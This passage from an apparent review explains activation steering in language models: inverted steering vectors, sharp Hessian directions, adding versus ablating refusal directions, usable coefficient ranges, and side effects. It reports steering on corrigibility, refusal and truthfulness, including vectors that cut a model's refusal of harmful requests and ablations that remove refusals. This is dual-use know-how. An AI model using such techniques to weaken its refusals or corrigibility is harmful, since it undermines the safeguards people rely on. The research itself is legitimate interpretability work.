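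Researchers often measure detection by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three positives have projections of 5, 3 and 2, and three negatives have 4, 1 and 0. The positive is higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a discriminability index d′ of about 2.7.

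In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found one direction in Gemma 2 2B that both detects and controls a behaviour. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped its output in the marks that set off a block of code. They computed the direction by subtracting the output vector for those marks from the one for an opening brace. Projections on this direction separated wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the marks from every reply. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

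Galeone and colleagues asked a model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. The difference-of-means direction separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000. Adding it should have made the model decline more often, but the model declined less often and invented more answers. This is not a clean reversal, because the positive examples were questions about invented things rather than refusals, and the model already made up answers to about 70% of them without steering. The direction may therefore have pointed towards a state in which the model usually fabricates.

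Many directions can detect the same concept. Galeone and colleagues built a second detector for invented things from the output vectors of typical opening words. It also separated the two sets almost perfectly, although its cosine with the first detector was only 0.11. Separation is therefore a poor criterion for choosing a steering vector. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, in experiments on conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B, the direction with the strongest separation steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear classifiers to directions along which interventions have a large effect. This improved steering substantially and reduced median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

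A vector can also steer a model toward a task that is hard to detect in the model's activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though applying the model's own output matrix to its activations does not reveal that task.

### How a later component could reverse the effect

The following example is an illustration of how a detector could steer backwards, not a finding about any model. An upstream component writes a signal s, which is +1 in text that shows a concept and −1 in text that does not. Another component writes a signal t with the same values. A later component reads s and writes −1.5s, so it works against the upstream signal. If t counts double, the score for the concept is

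s − 1.5s + 2t = 2t − 0.5s

| Case | s | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Negative text | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Negative text, 2 added to s | +1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Positive text, 2 subtracted from s | −1 | +1 | +2.5 |

In ordinary text, s and t always agree, so s detects the concept perfectly. Steering changes s but not t. Adding to s then lowers the score, because the later component more than cancels the direct contribution.

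Real models contain components that counteract a signal in this way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, described an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whichever token the model is already predicting. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, looked for such components in four newer models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the verdict. They gradually moved the signal in these core neurons from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict.

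Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and their contributions changed roughly linearly with the core signal. Sixteen reinforced the signal, and 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, opposed it. They had selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Despite the counterweights, reversing the core signal cut the support for the correct verdict by more than half, so the core neurons drove the verdict in the expected direction. A detector would steer backwards, as in the invented example, only if the opposing effects exceeded all the effects in the signal's favour.

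### Inverted steering vectors

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detect a concept well but consistently suppress it when added. They call these inverted steering vectors, and call those with the expected effect regular. An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, unlike a vector that works on average but moves some inputs (the anti-steerable ones) the wrong way.

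The study covers Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, and five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopic reward, refusal and truthfulness. Torop and colleagues steered single attention heads rather than whole layers. The attention part of a layer contains several parallel heads. Each produces a short vector, which a matrix converts into a vector that is added to the residual stream. The researchers took the difference of means of one head's outputs and added a multiple of it to that head's output. Because the matrix is linear, this still adds a fixed vector to the residual stream.

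For the main experiment, they built the vectors from answer letters to multiple-choice questions and scored the steered model on answer letters. They tested every head whose vector had an AUC of at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness, with more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200. They discarded coefficients that made the model give more invalid answers than it did without steering, or choose the same option more than 80% of the time.

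Torop and colleagues judged each vector by three criteria:

- Discrimination is the AUC of projections on the vector.
- Effect, for an inverted vector, is the highest average concept score at any coefficient of zero or below, minus the lowest at any coefficient of zero or above. For a regular vector, the two sides change places.
- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the coefficient and the average concept score. It is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

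One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, an effect of 0.5 and a monotonicity of −1. It separated wealth-seeking answers from the others almost perfectly, but every increase in its coefficient made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

These criteria do not require the two signs to have similar effects. Both of the following invented vectors have an effect of 0.5 and a monotonicity of −1, but subtracting the second one hardly does anything:

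| Coefficient | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs work in reverse | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mainly addition works in reverse | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues selected the three vectors with the largest inverted effect among those with a monotonicity of −0.5 or lower. They selected three regular vectors in the same way from those with a monotonicity of at least 0.5, then measured all 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors again on held-out questions. They wanted to show that inversion exists in every combination and selected equal numbers of each type, so 45 out of 90 is not an estimate of how often inversion happens.

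The vectors came from answer letters, so some might oppose a feature of the answer format rather than the concept. But Torop and colleagues also found inverted vectors in free text, where they built the vectors from whole replies and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the output. They showed a few examples but did not search exhaustively, because generating and judging text for every head would have taken too many resources.

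Inversion may be easier to find in single heads than in whole layers. One head supplies only part of the residual stream, and the other heads still carry the original value of the concept, as t does in the invented example. A vector built from the full residual stream captures more of what distinguishes positive from negative text at that point. This is a guess, since Torop and colleagues did not test whole layers.

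### Predicting the sign from later heads

Steering a head with its own vector always raises that head's projection, whether or not the model then shows more of the concept. Torop and colleagues call this "spoofing" the concept's presence. They reasoned that later heads might show whether the rest of the model responds as if the concept were present or absent, and tested this in four steps.

1. They gave the model a question without an answer and added αv to the output of the head under test.
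2. At each later head that also detected the concept well, they recorded how much the projection on that head's own vector changed. They averaged the change over the questions and divided it by the standard deviation of that projection across unsteered questions.
3. They repeated this for a range of coefficients and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the representation response of that later head.
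4. They averaged the slopes over all the later heads to get the spoof score. A positive score predicts a regular vector and a negative score an inverted one.

Suppose a later head's projection has a standard deviation of 2. Adding the vector once lowers the projection by 0.6 on average, and subtracting it raises the projection by 0.6. In standard deviations, the responses are −0.3 and +0.3, so the slope is −0.3. If two other later heads have slopes of −0.1 and +0.1, the spoof score is −0.1, which predicts inversion.

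The spoof score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUC of 0.91. The sign of the score alone classified 81% of the vectors correctly, or about 73 of the 90. When Torop and colleagues kept only the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUC rose to 0.99.

Accuracy would probably be lower for heads in general, since these 90 had unusually large effects. A negative score is also less reliable evidence of inversion when few heads are inverted. If 10% of heads were inverted and the test classified 81% of each type correctly, it would correctly flag 8.1% of all heads as inverted and wrongly flag another 17.1%, so only about a third of the heads with a negative score would be inverted.

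The test is fast because the model only has to read the questions. For corrigibility in Gemma, each coefficient took 3 seconds, compared with almost 3 minutes to generate steered replies. The test also shows that the two types of vector differ before the model writes its first token, but it doesn't show why. Torop and colleagues call the downstream pattern a diagnostic correlate of the vectors' different causal roles, not the explanation. They did not identify any component that reverses the signal, so the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured are only a possible mechanism.

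### Flipping the sign of inverted heads

Inverted heads are a problem for Inference-Time Intervention, a widely used method from 2023. It ranks attention heads by how well they detect a concept, then steers the top-ranked heads with the same sign. If some of these are inverted, they counteract the others. Torop and colleagues modified the method by reversing the sign for every head with a negative spoof score.

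They compared the two versions on free text in 30 experiments, promoting and suppressing each of the five concepts in each of the three models. They used separate validation questions to choose the coefficient and the number of heads, from 8 to 128, for each version, and allowed at most 5% of replies to degenerate. Flipping signs improved the result in 27 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three failures were in Qwen, and the researchers do not explain them.

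Truthfulness in Gemma shows what went wrong without the flips. The unsteered model scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Aim | Same sign for all heads | Signs flipped where needed |
|---|---|---|
| More truthful | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Less truthful | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With one sign for all heads, steering to promote truthfulness had no effect, and steering to suppress it made the model more truthful. For promotion, the search had selected a coefficient of 0.25, the smallest available, which nearly turned steering off. With the flips, it selected 8.

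The smallest gains may be sampling noise, but 27 improvements out of 30 are hard to attribute to chance. Steering can therefore fall short because some heads respond strongly in the wrong direction, not only because some respond weakly. For two-way steering, a researcher should determine the sign of each vector from its effects, even when the vector aligns with the positive examples.

### The most sensitive directions

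Flipping the sign works only if the vector consistently steers the wrong way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied a different fault, in which a small part of the steering vector disrupts the output with either sign.

They picked a token that marks the start of the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as −log p for that token. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector. If moving a distance x along some direction has slope b and curvature λ, the loss changes by about

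bx + ½λx²

Azizi and colleagues call directions with large curvature sharp and those with little curvature flat. In this invented example, both directions have a slope of −0.2, so a small step along either makes the desired token more likely:

| Direction | Curvature | Change in loss at x = +1 | Change in loss at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| Flat | 0.02 | −0.19 | +0.21 |

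Steering works both ways along the flat direction. A full step along the sharp direction makes the desired token less likely whether the sign is positive or negative, because the curvature term is larger than the slope term.

Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks (positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal) at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. In each condition, they estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and took the part of the steering vector that lay along them. This part held only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so stretching it to the whole vector's length meant enlarging it about 4.5 to 10 times. They then added the stretched part with positive coefficients.

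Azizi and colleagues report that this reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs. However, they counted an input as reversed if the desired token was less likely than an undesired one after steering, without comparing against the unsteered model. If steering raises the desired token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers the undesired token's from 0.30 to 0.25, it has helped, but the input still counts as reversed. Steering along random directions also gave reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. The result is therefore convincing where the rate was close to 100%, as for refusal in Llama, and weak where it was near 53%.

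Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to later layers amplifying small movements along sharp directions by amounts that vary from input to input. This explains large, erratic effects, but not effects that go the wrong way on every input. General damage to the model may partly explain those, since steering with the sharp part alone at a coefficient of 5 made 70% to 100% of replies in the refusal task incoherent.

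Removing the sharp part gives the best evidence that it does harm. The remaining vector has a cosine of at least 0.97 with the original, but it produced better free text in all 25 conditions tested. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. Adding the original vector, which should have increased refusals, lowered the rate to between 36% and 44%, while adding the vector without its sharp part raised it to between 88% and 98%.

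Reversing the ordinary vector was much less reliable. On honest disagreement, where the ordinary vector seemed to be inverted, reversing it made the replies worse in 6 of 10 conditions. Reversing it helped in four refusal conditions, for instance from 44% to 68% in Qwen, but removing the sharp part instead gave 98%. A vector that steers the wrong way may need its sign changed or some of its content removed. Testing both signs distinguishes the two cases, because only a truly inverted vector works well in reverse.

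### Adding and ablating as separate tests

The model may not rely on a direction, even one that detects a concept and promotes it when added. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while ablating it (removing the activation's component along it) tests whether it is necessary.

Suppose a model refuses when either of two features is active. Adding the first feature produces a refusal, so that feature is sufficient. But ablating it has no effect when the second is active, so it isn't necessary. If the model refuses only when both features are active, ablating the first prevents refusals, while adding it alone does not cause them.

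*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction passed both tests in each model. For general refusals, such as declining a harmless question because the model was told to refuse everything, neither a single direction nor a set of five passed both tests. In Llama, adding the directions produced refusals, but ablating them prevented hardly any. In Qwen, ablation changed the behaviour but also made the text less coherent, so it was not a clean test of necessity.

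A direction can also partly pass the second test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction that derails a model's replies when added. Ablating it reduced derailed replies from 21 of 50 to 9 in one run and from 23 of 50 to 5 in another. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most replies but did not stop the derailments, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the reduction. The direction therefore accounted for most but not all of the derailments.

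Ablation sets the projection onto a direction to zero, whereas steering with a negative coefficient can push it well below zero. Subtracting the direction in this way may therefore suppress a behaviour that survives ablation, for example by weakening the answer in some other way. If a negative coefficient reduces the behaviour, that is evidence that the intervention works, but it doesn't establish that the model was using the direction to produce the behaviour.

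## What else changes when the shift is large

Premise 7 is that the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact. A vector could satisfy the other six premises and still be useless if the coefficient that removes flattery also makes the model write gibberish or do arithmetic worse. For small coefficients, the loss in predictive quality grows roughly with the square of the coefficient. At extreme coefficients, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Between these extremes, a researcher needs to know how far they can steer in each direction and what else changes as the coefficient grows.

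### The usable range

The usable range is the set of coefficients α, positive and negative, at which the model still writes coherent and relevant text. If Q(α) is a quality score and q is the lowest acceptable value, the range runs from a negative limit α₋ to a positive limit α₊, with Q(α) ≥ q throughout. The arithmetic of steering does not guarantee that these limits are equal in size.

Suppose the steering vector has length 4, the model's ordinary activation has a projection of +1 onto its direction, and the text breaks down once the projection leaves the interval from −5 to +5. The limits on the steering coefficient are then (5 − 1) / 4 = 1 and (−5 − 1) / 4 = −1.5. A researcher who measured only the positive limit and assumed symmetry would stop at −1, a third short of the negative limit. If the ordinary projection were −1 instead, the limits would be +1.5 and −1, and the same assumption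 would lead the researcher to use a coefficient of −1.5, which moves the projection to −7, past the breakdown point at −5.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, calibrated the strength of about 50 difference-of-means vectors in each of three models. They expressed strength as a fraction of the average activation length at the steered layer. For each vector, they looked for the widest range of strengths in which the unsteered model's perplexity on every sampled reply rose by at most 20% and no reply was too repetitive.

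| Model | Narrowest window | Widest window |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | ±0.008 | ±0.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | ±0.02 | ±0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ±0.3 | ±0.8 |

Even after scaling by activation length, the least tolerant vector in Qwen withstood a push five times as large as the most tolerant vector in Gemma-3-4B did. Scaling therefore makes coefficients comparable as distances, but the same scaled coefficient can be safe in one model and too large in another.

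These windows are symmetric, so they don't give a separate limit for each sign. If addition broke the text at 0.03 and subtraction only at 0.06, the window would be about ±0.03, leaving out half of the usable negative range. The result also depends on the tests, since a fluent but off-topic reply could pass both.

### Trait scores that rise and then fall

Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 in their study of 50 behaviours, which later papers cite as *What Can We Actually Steer?*. Their judge model graded coherence and relevance to the question as well as the trait.

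The trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped steeply throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. The trait score fell after its peak because a judge can't recognise conscientiousness in text that no longer makes sense. Increasing the coefficient on a vector with a weak effect can therefore weaken the trait further. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, did benefit from stronger steering.

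Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. When Bas and Novak instead told a model to adopt the trait, its replies scored about 80 for relevance and 88 for coherence. The steered averages include coefficients that nobody would use in practice, so careful steering reduces relevance and coherence less than these averages suggest.

The size of the dataset also affected the range of usable coefficients. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples tolerated higher ones before quality collapsed. Noisier vectors from small datasets would explain this, because a larger coefficient amplifies the noise along with the concept. The sweep used only positive coefficients, so it didn't measure a negative limit for any of the 50 behaviours.

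A 2024 Anthropic study of feature steering had already described a range of moderate strengths on both sides of zero. Feature steering moves activations along directions found by a separately trained network. More recently, a study of steered summaries in the Findings of EACL 2026 reported a trade-off between control and text quality.

The range can shrink when the prompts change. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of controlling a model, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. They then fixed one strength for each method and repeated the test with 50 of the concepts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2.

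| Model and method | Language | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, difference of means | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 2B, difference of means | Others | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2B, written instruction | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2B, written instruction | Others | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 9B, difference of means | English | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
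| 9B, difference of means | Others | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

In the smaller model, the vector had the same effect on the concept in the other languages as in English, but its side effects were more than twice as large. A limit measured on English prompts would therefore be too high for the other languages. The written instruction did better on every measure, and Yang and colleagues found no form of activation steering that expressed concepts more strongly than the instruction without also causing greater side effects overall. But an instruction has no coefficient to vary, and these concepts were things for the model to mention, which are easy to ask for in words.

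### Staying among the activations the model knows

One explanation for the breakdown is that a large shift moves activations out of the region the model normally uses, so later layers receive inputs unlike any from training. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) bases a method on this idea. It gives each token the largest coefficient that keeps its activation among those of the positive examples, instead of using one coefficient for all tokens.

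1. They collect activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour, and of prompts on which it doesn't. The difference of means is the steering vector.
2. They keep only the directions along which these activations vary most, enough to cover 40% of the variance.
3. They measure the distance d from the positive mean, dividing by the spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the positive examples fall.
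4. For each token, they solve d(h + αv)² ≤ ε² for the largest α. The left side is quadratic in α, so a formula gives the answer directly. If no coefficient brings the activation inside the region, they use the one that brings it closest.

In an invented example, the positive activations average (2, 0) with standard deviations of 1 and 2, v = (4, 0), and ε = 2. The condition is then (x − 2)² + (y/2)² ≤ 4.

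| Activation | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 1.5 | (4, 0) |
| (−2, 2) | 1.43 | (3.73, 2) |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | (4, 0) |
| (6, 0) | −0.5 | (4, 0) |
| (−2, 5) | 1 | (2, 5), still outside |

A fixed coefficient of 1.5 would move the third activation to (8, 0), six standard deviations beyond the positive mean, while this rule stops it at two standard deviations. The rule still makes the largest shift it allows, moving activations to the far edge of the positive region, whereas target projection normally moves them to the middle.

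Vogels and colleagues tested the method on free text about hallucination, myopic reward and harmful requests. Among replies that lacked the intended behaviour, their score is the share that steering corrected. The score turns negative when steering spoils replies that already had the behaviour. The table shows the average score across the three tasks.

| Model | Score, fixed shift (α = 1) | Score, limited shift | Perplexity, fixed shift | Perplexity, limited shift |
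|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 5.54 | 5.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 2.96 | 3.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 4.73 | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.29 | 0.43 | 5.15 | 5.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.56 | 3.20 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.64 | 4.13 | 4.60 |

The limited shift had a larger effect and slightly higher perplexity in every model. It also steered more strongly, with coefficients in Gemma-2-2B averaging 0.12 to 0.33 over layers and tokens, compared with 0.08 for the fixed shift. The only other fixed coefficient in the comparison was 1.5, so a fixed shift tuned for each task might reduce the difference in effect. On harmful requests in Gemma-2-2B, the plain shift at α = 1 matched the new method (0.93 against 0.92) with lower perplexity.

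Vogels and colleagues support their explanation by comparing the limited shift with a rival method called MERA, which raises each activation's projection to a preset level without checking whether the result is normal. On the harmful requests in Gemma-2-2B, MERA's coefficients averaged 0.28 and perplexity reached 18.1, compared with 0.12 and 7.9 for the limited shift. One reply broke down into repetitions of the word "here". Yet on myopic reward, the limited shift's coefficients averaged 0.33, higher than MERA's 0.28, and perplexity was only 4.0. The size of the shift alone therefore doesn't predict whether the output will collapse. This fits the idea that where an activation ends up matters more than how far it moves, but MERA may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had set its level using a dataset of spam messages.

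The method doesn't stop an activation from leaving the normal region along the directions that step 2 discards, which hold 60% of the variance. It also defines the region from activations at the last tokens of prompts but steers the tokens of the reply, whose activations may normally lie elsewhere.

Vogels and colleagues describe the rule only for steering towards the positive examples. To set a separate limit for steering the other way, one could fit a second region to the negative examples and take the most negative coefficient that stays inside it.

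### Features that share the direction

Even a coefficient well inside the usable range can change other behaviours, because the vector may contain more than the intended concept. Testing both signs also helps distinguish these changes from general disturbance, which would not reverse with the sign.

Yang and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They had noticed that some weak positive shifts raised accuracy above the unsteered model's. When they reversed the shifts in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, some of the gains vanished and others became losses. The losses are better evidence than the vanished gains that the vector shares something with the ability to answer the questions, because a gain due to luck would also vanish. The check covers one benchmark and one small model, but it shows why a shift that does no harm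 at a coefficient of 1 may still do harm at −1.

Ong and colleagues looked for such links among 67 behaviours, including empathy, brevity and strictness in refusing. They steered along each vector at five strengths, with four samples at each strength on 96 prompts. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, graded every reply for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured each side effect by fitting a straight line to these scores and multiplying its slope by the width of the window.

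Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal coefficient. That control was small, but the gap is too wide for general disturbance to plausibly explain the side effects.

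About 64% of the variation followed one pattern. A vector that changed initiative tended to change examples and step-by-step explanation in the same direction, and brevity in the opposite direction. Subtracting a vector for initiative is therefore likely to produce shorter answers with fewer examples. Reply length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so the judge's scores did not simply reflect length.

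Some behaviours were easily disturbed whichever vector was used, and the size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on which was steered. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour.

Like steerability, these slopes can't show whether addition and subtraction contributed equally. Ong and colleagues found significant curvature on 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, though it was usually slight. It would still be worth measuring addition and subtraction separately for a particular pair of behaviours.

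### Why similarity cannot predict a one-way effect

Researchers often check for side effects by computing the cosine between two steering vectors. They reason that if the politeness vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal vector, steering towards politeness should not affect refusal.

Ong and colleagues found pairs of behaviours for which no such check could give the right answer. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes caveats, while a model steered to admit ignorance has less to add. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other. Retests confirmed all 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 that could be retested in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

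The effect of steering along v_A on behaviour B can differ from the effect of steering along v_B on behaviour A. For a small shift, the first effect is g_B · v_A and the second is g_A · v_B, where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two behaviours' scores. The cosine between v_A and v_B is the same in either order, so a forecast based on it alone is the same for both effects.

Take these invented values for thoroughness (A) and disclosure (B):

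- v_A = (1, 0) and g_A = (1, −1)
- v_B = (0.6, 0.8) and g_B = (0.5, 1)

Adding the thoroughness vector (A) increases thoroughness by 1 and disclosure by 0.5. Adding the disclosure vector (B) increases disclosure by 1.1 but changes thoroughness by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The two side effects have opposite signs, even though the cosine between the vectors is 0.6 in both cases. They also have opposite signs when each vector is subtracted instead, since subtracting A reduces disclosure and subtracting B increases thoroughness.

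In the measured data, the plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. The cosine with the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the actual change in refusal. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that a vector is safe to use.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast depends on which of the two behaviours is steered. They fit a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steered layer, and train a linear probe r_B to recognise behaviour B at that later layer. The predicted effect on B of steering A is (W v_A) · r_B, which can differ in sign from (W v_B) · r_A, the predicted effect on A of steering B. Fitting W and training the probes require no steering.

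For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But the plain cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own largest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in any model. Most mutual effects share a sign, so the cosine can do well on average while failing on every one-way pair. The new method can make predictions for behaviours that have no working steering vector, but it can't replace measuring the behaviours that matter.

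### Attention drawn away from relevant tokens

Steering can also make a model lose track of its prompt. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and a softmax over the resulting scores determines how much the head takes from each. *Don't Lose Focus* examines what happens when a steering vector r, multiplied by a strength λ, is added to the query:

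score(j) → score(j) + λ(r · k(j)) / √d

Here k(j) is the key of token j and d is the length of the query. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the attention weights, so steering works by raising the scores of some keys relative to others.

Suppose one relevant token has an attention score of 4 and twenty irrelevant ones have scores of 0. The relevant token receives 73% of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 1 and raises the others by 1, its share falls to 27%. Reversing the vector raises the share to 95%. For this head and prompt, only one sign of the vector shifts attention to the irrelevant tokens. However, a model has many heads, and the harmful sign can differ between them.

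Real attention is similarly concentrated. On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, more so at higher strengths.

A vector added to queries acts only by changing attention, so removing every part that changes attention to avoid side effects would also remove the steering. When directions that covered just 20% of the variation in the keys were removed from the vector, performance on reasoning and arithmetic recovered, but most of the steering towards truthfulness disappeared.

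Their method, key-orthogonal projection, is more selective. It removes the components of r that change the score gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens, and keeps those that redistribute attention within either group. Suppose relevant and irrelevant keys differ by (2, 0), two relevant keys differ by (0, 1), and r is (−1, 2). Ignoring the scaling by √d, steering narrows the score gap between relevant and irrelevant keys by 2 and changes the gap between the two relevant keys by 2. Removing the first component of r leaves (0, 2), which changes only the gap between the two relevant keys, still by 2.

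To find the components to remove, the researchers record the key differences Δk between heavily and lightly attended tokens on ordinary tasks. The expected squared change in the gap is

(λ² / d) · rᵀ E[Δk Δkᵀ] r

They remove the directions that contribute most to this quantity, and only in the heads most prone to the problem. Across their benchmarks, this cut the performance loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. As few as 250 calibration examples were enough to recover much of the lost performance. Removing the directions restored performance, so the evidence that lost attention causes part of the damage is stronger than a correlation.

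The formula contains λ², so it treats both signs alike, and one corrected vector can be used for both addition and subtraction. However, the correction also removes components that would have strengthened attention to the relevant tokens under one of the signs. The correction applies only to vectors added to queries. An ordinary steering vector in the residual stream also changes the keys, the information that attention carries, and the input to the feed-forward networks, and correcting the queries would not remove those disturbances.
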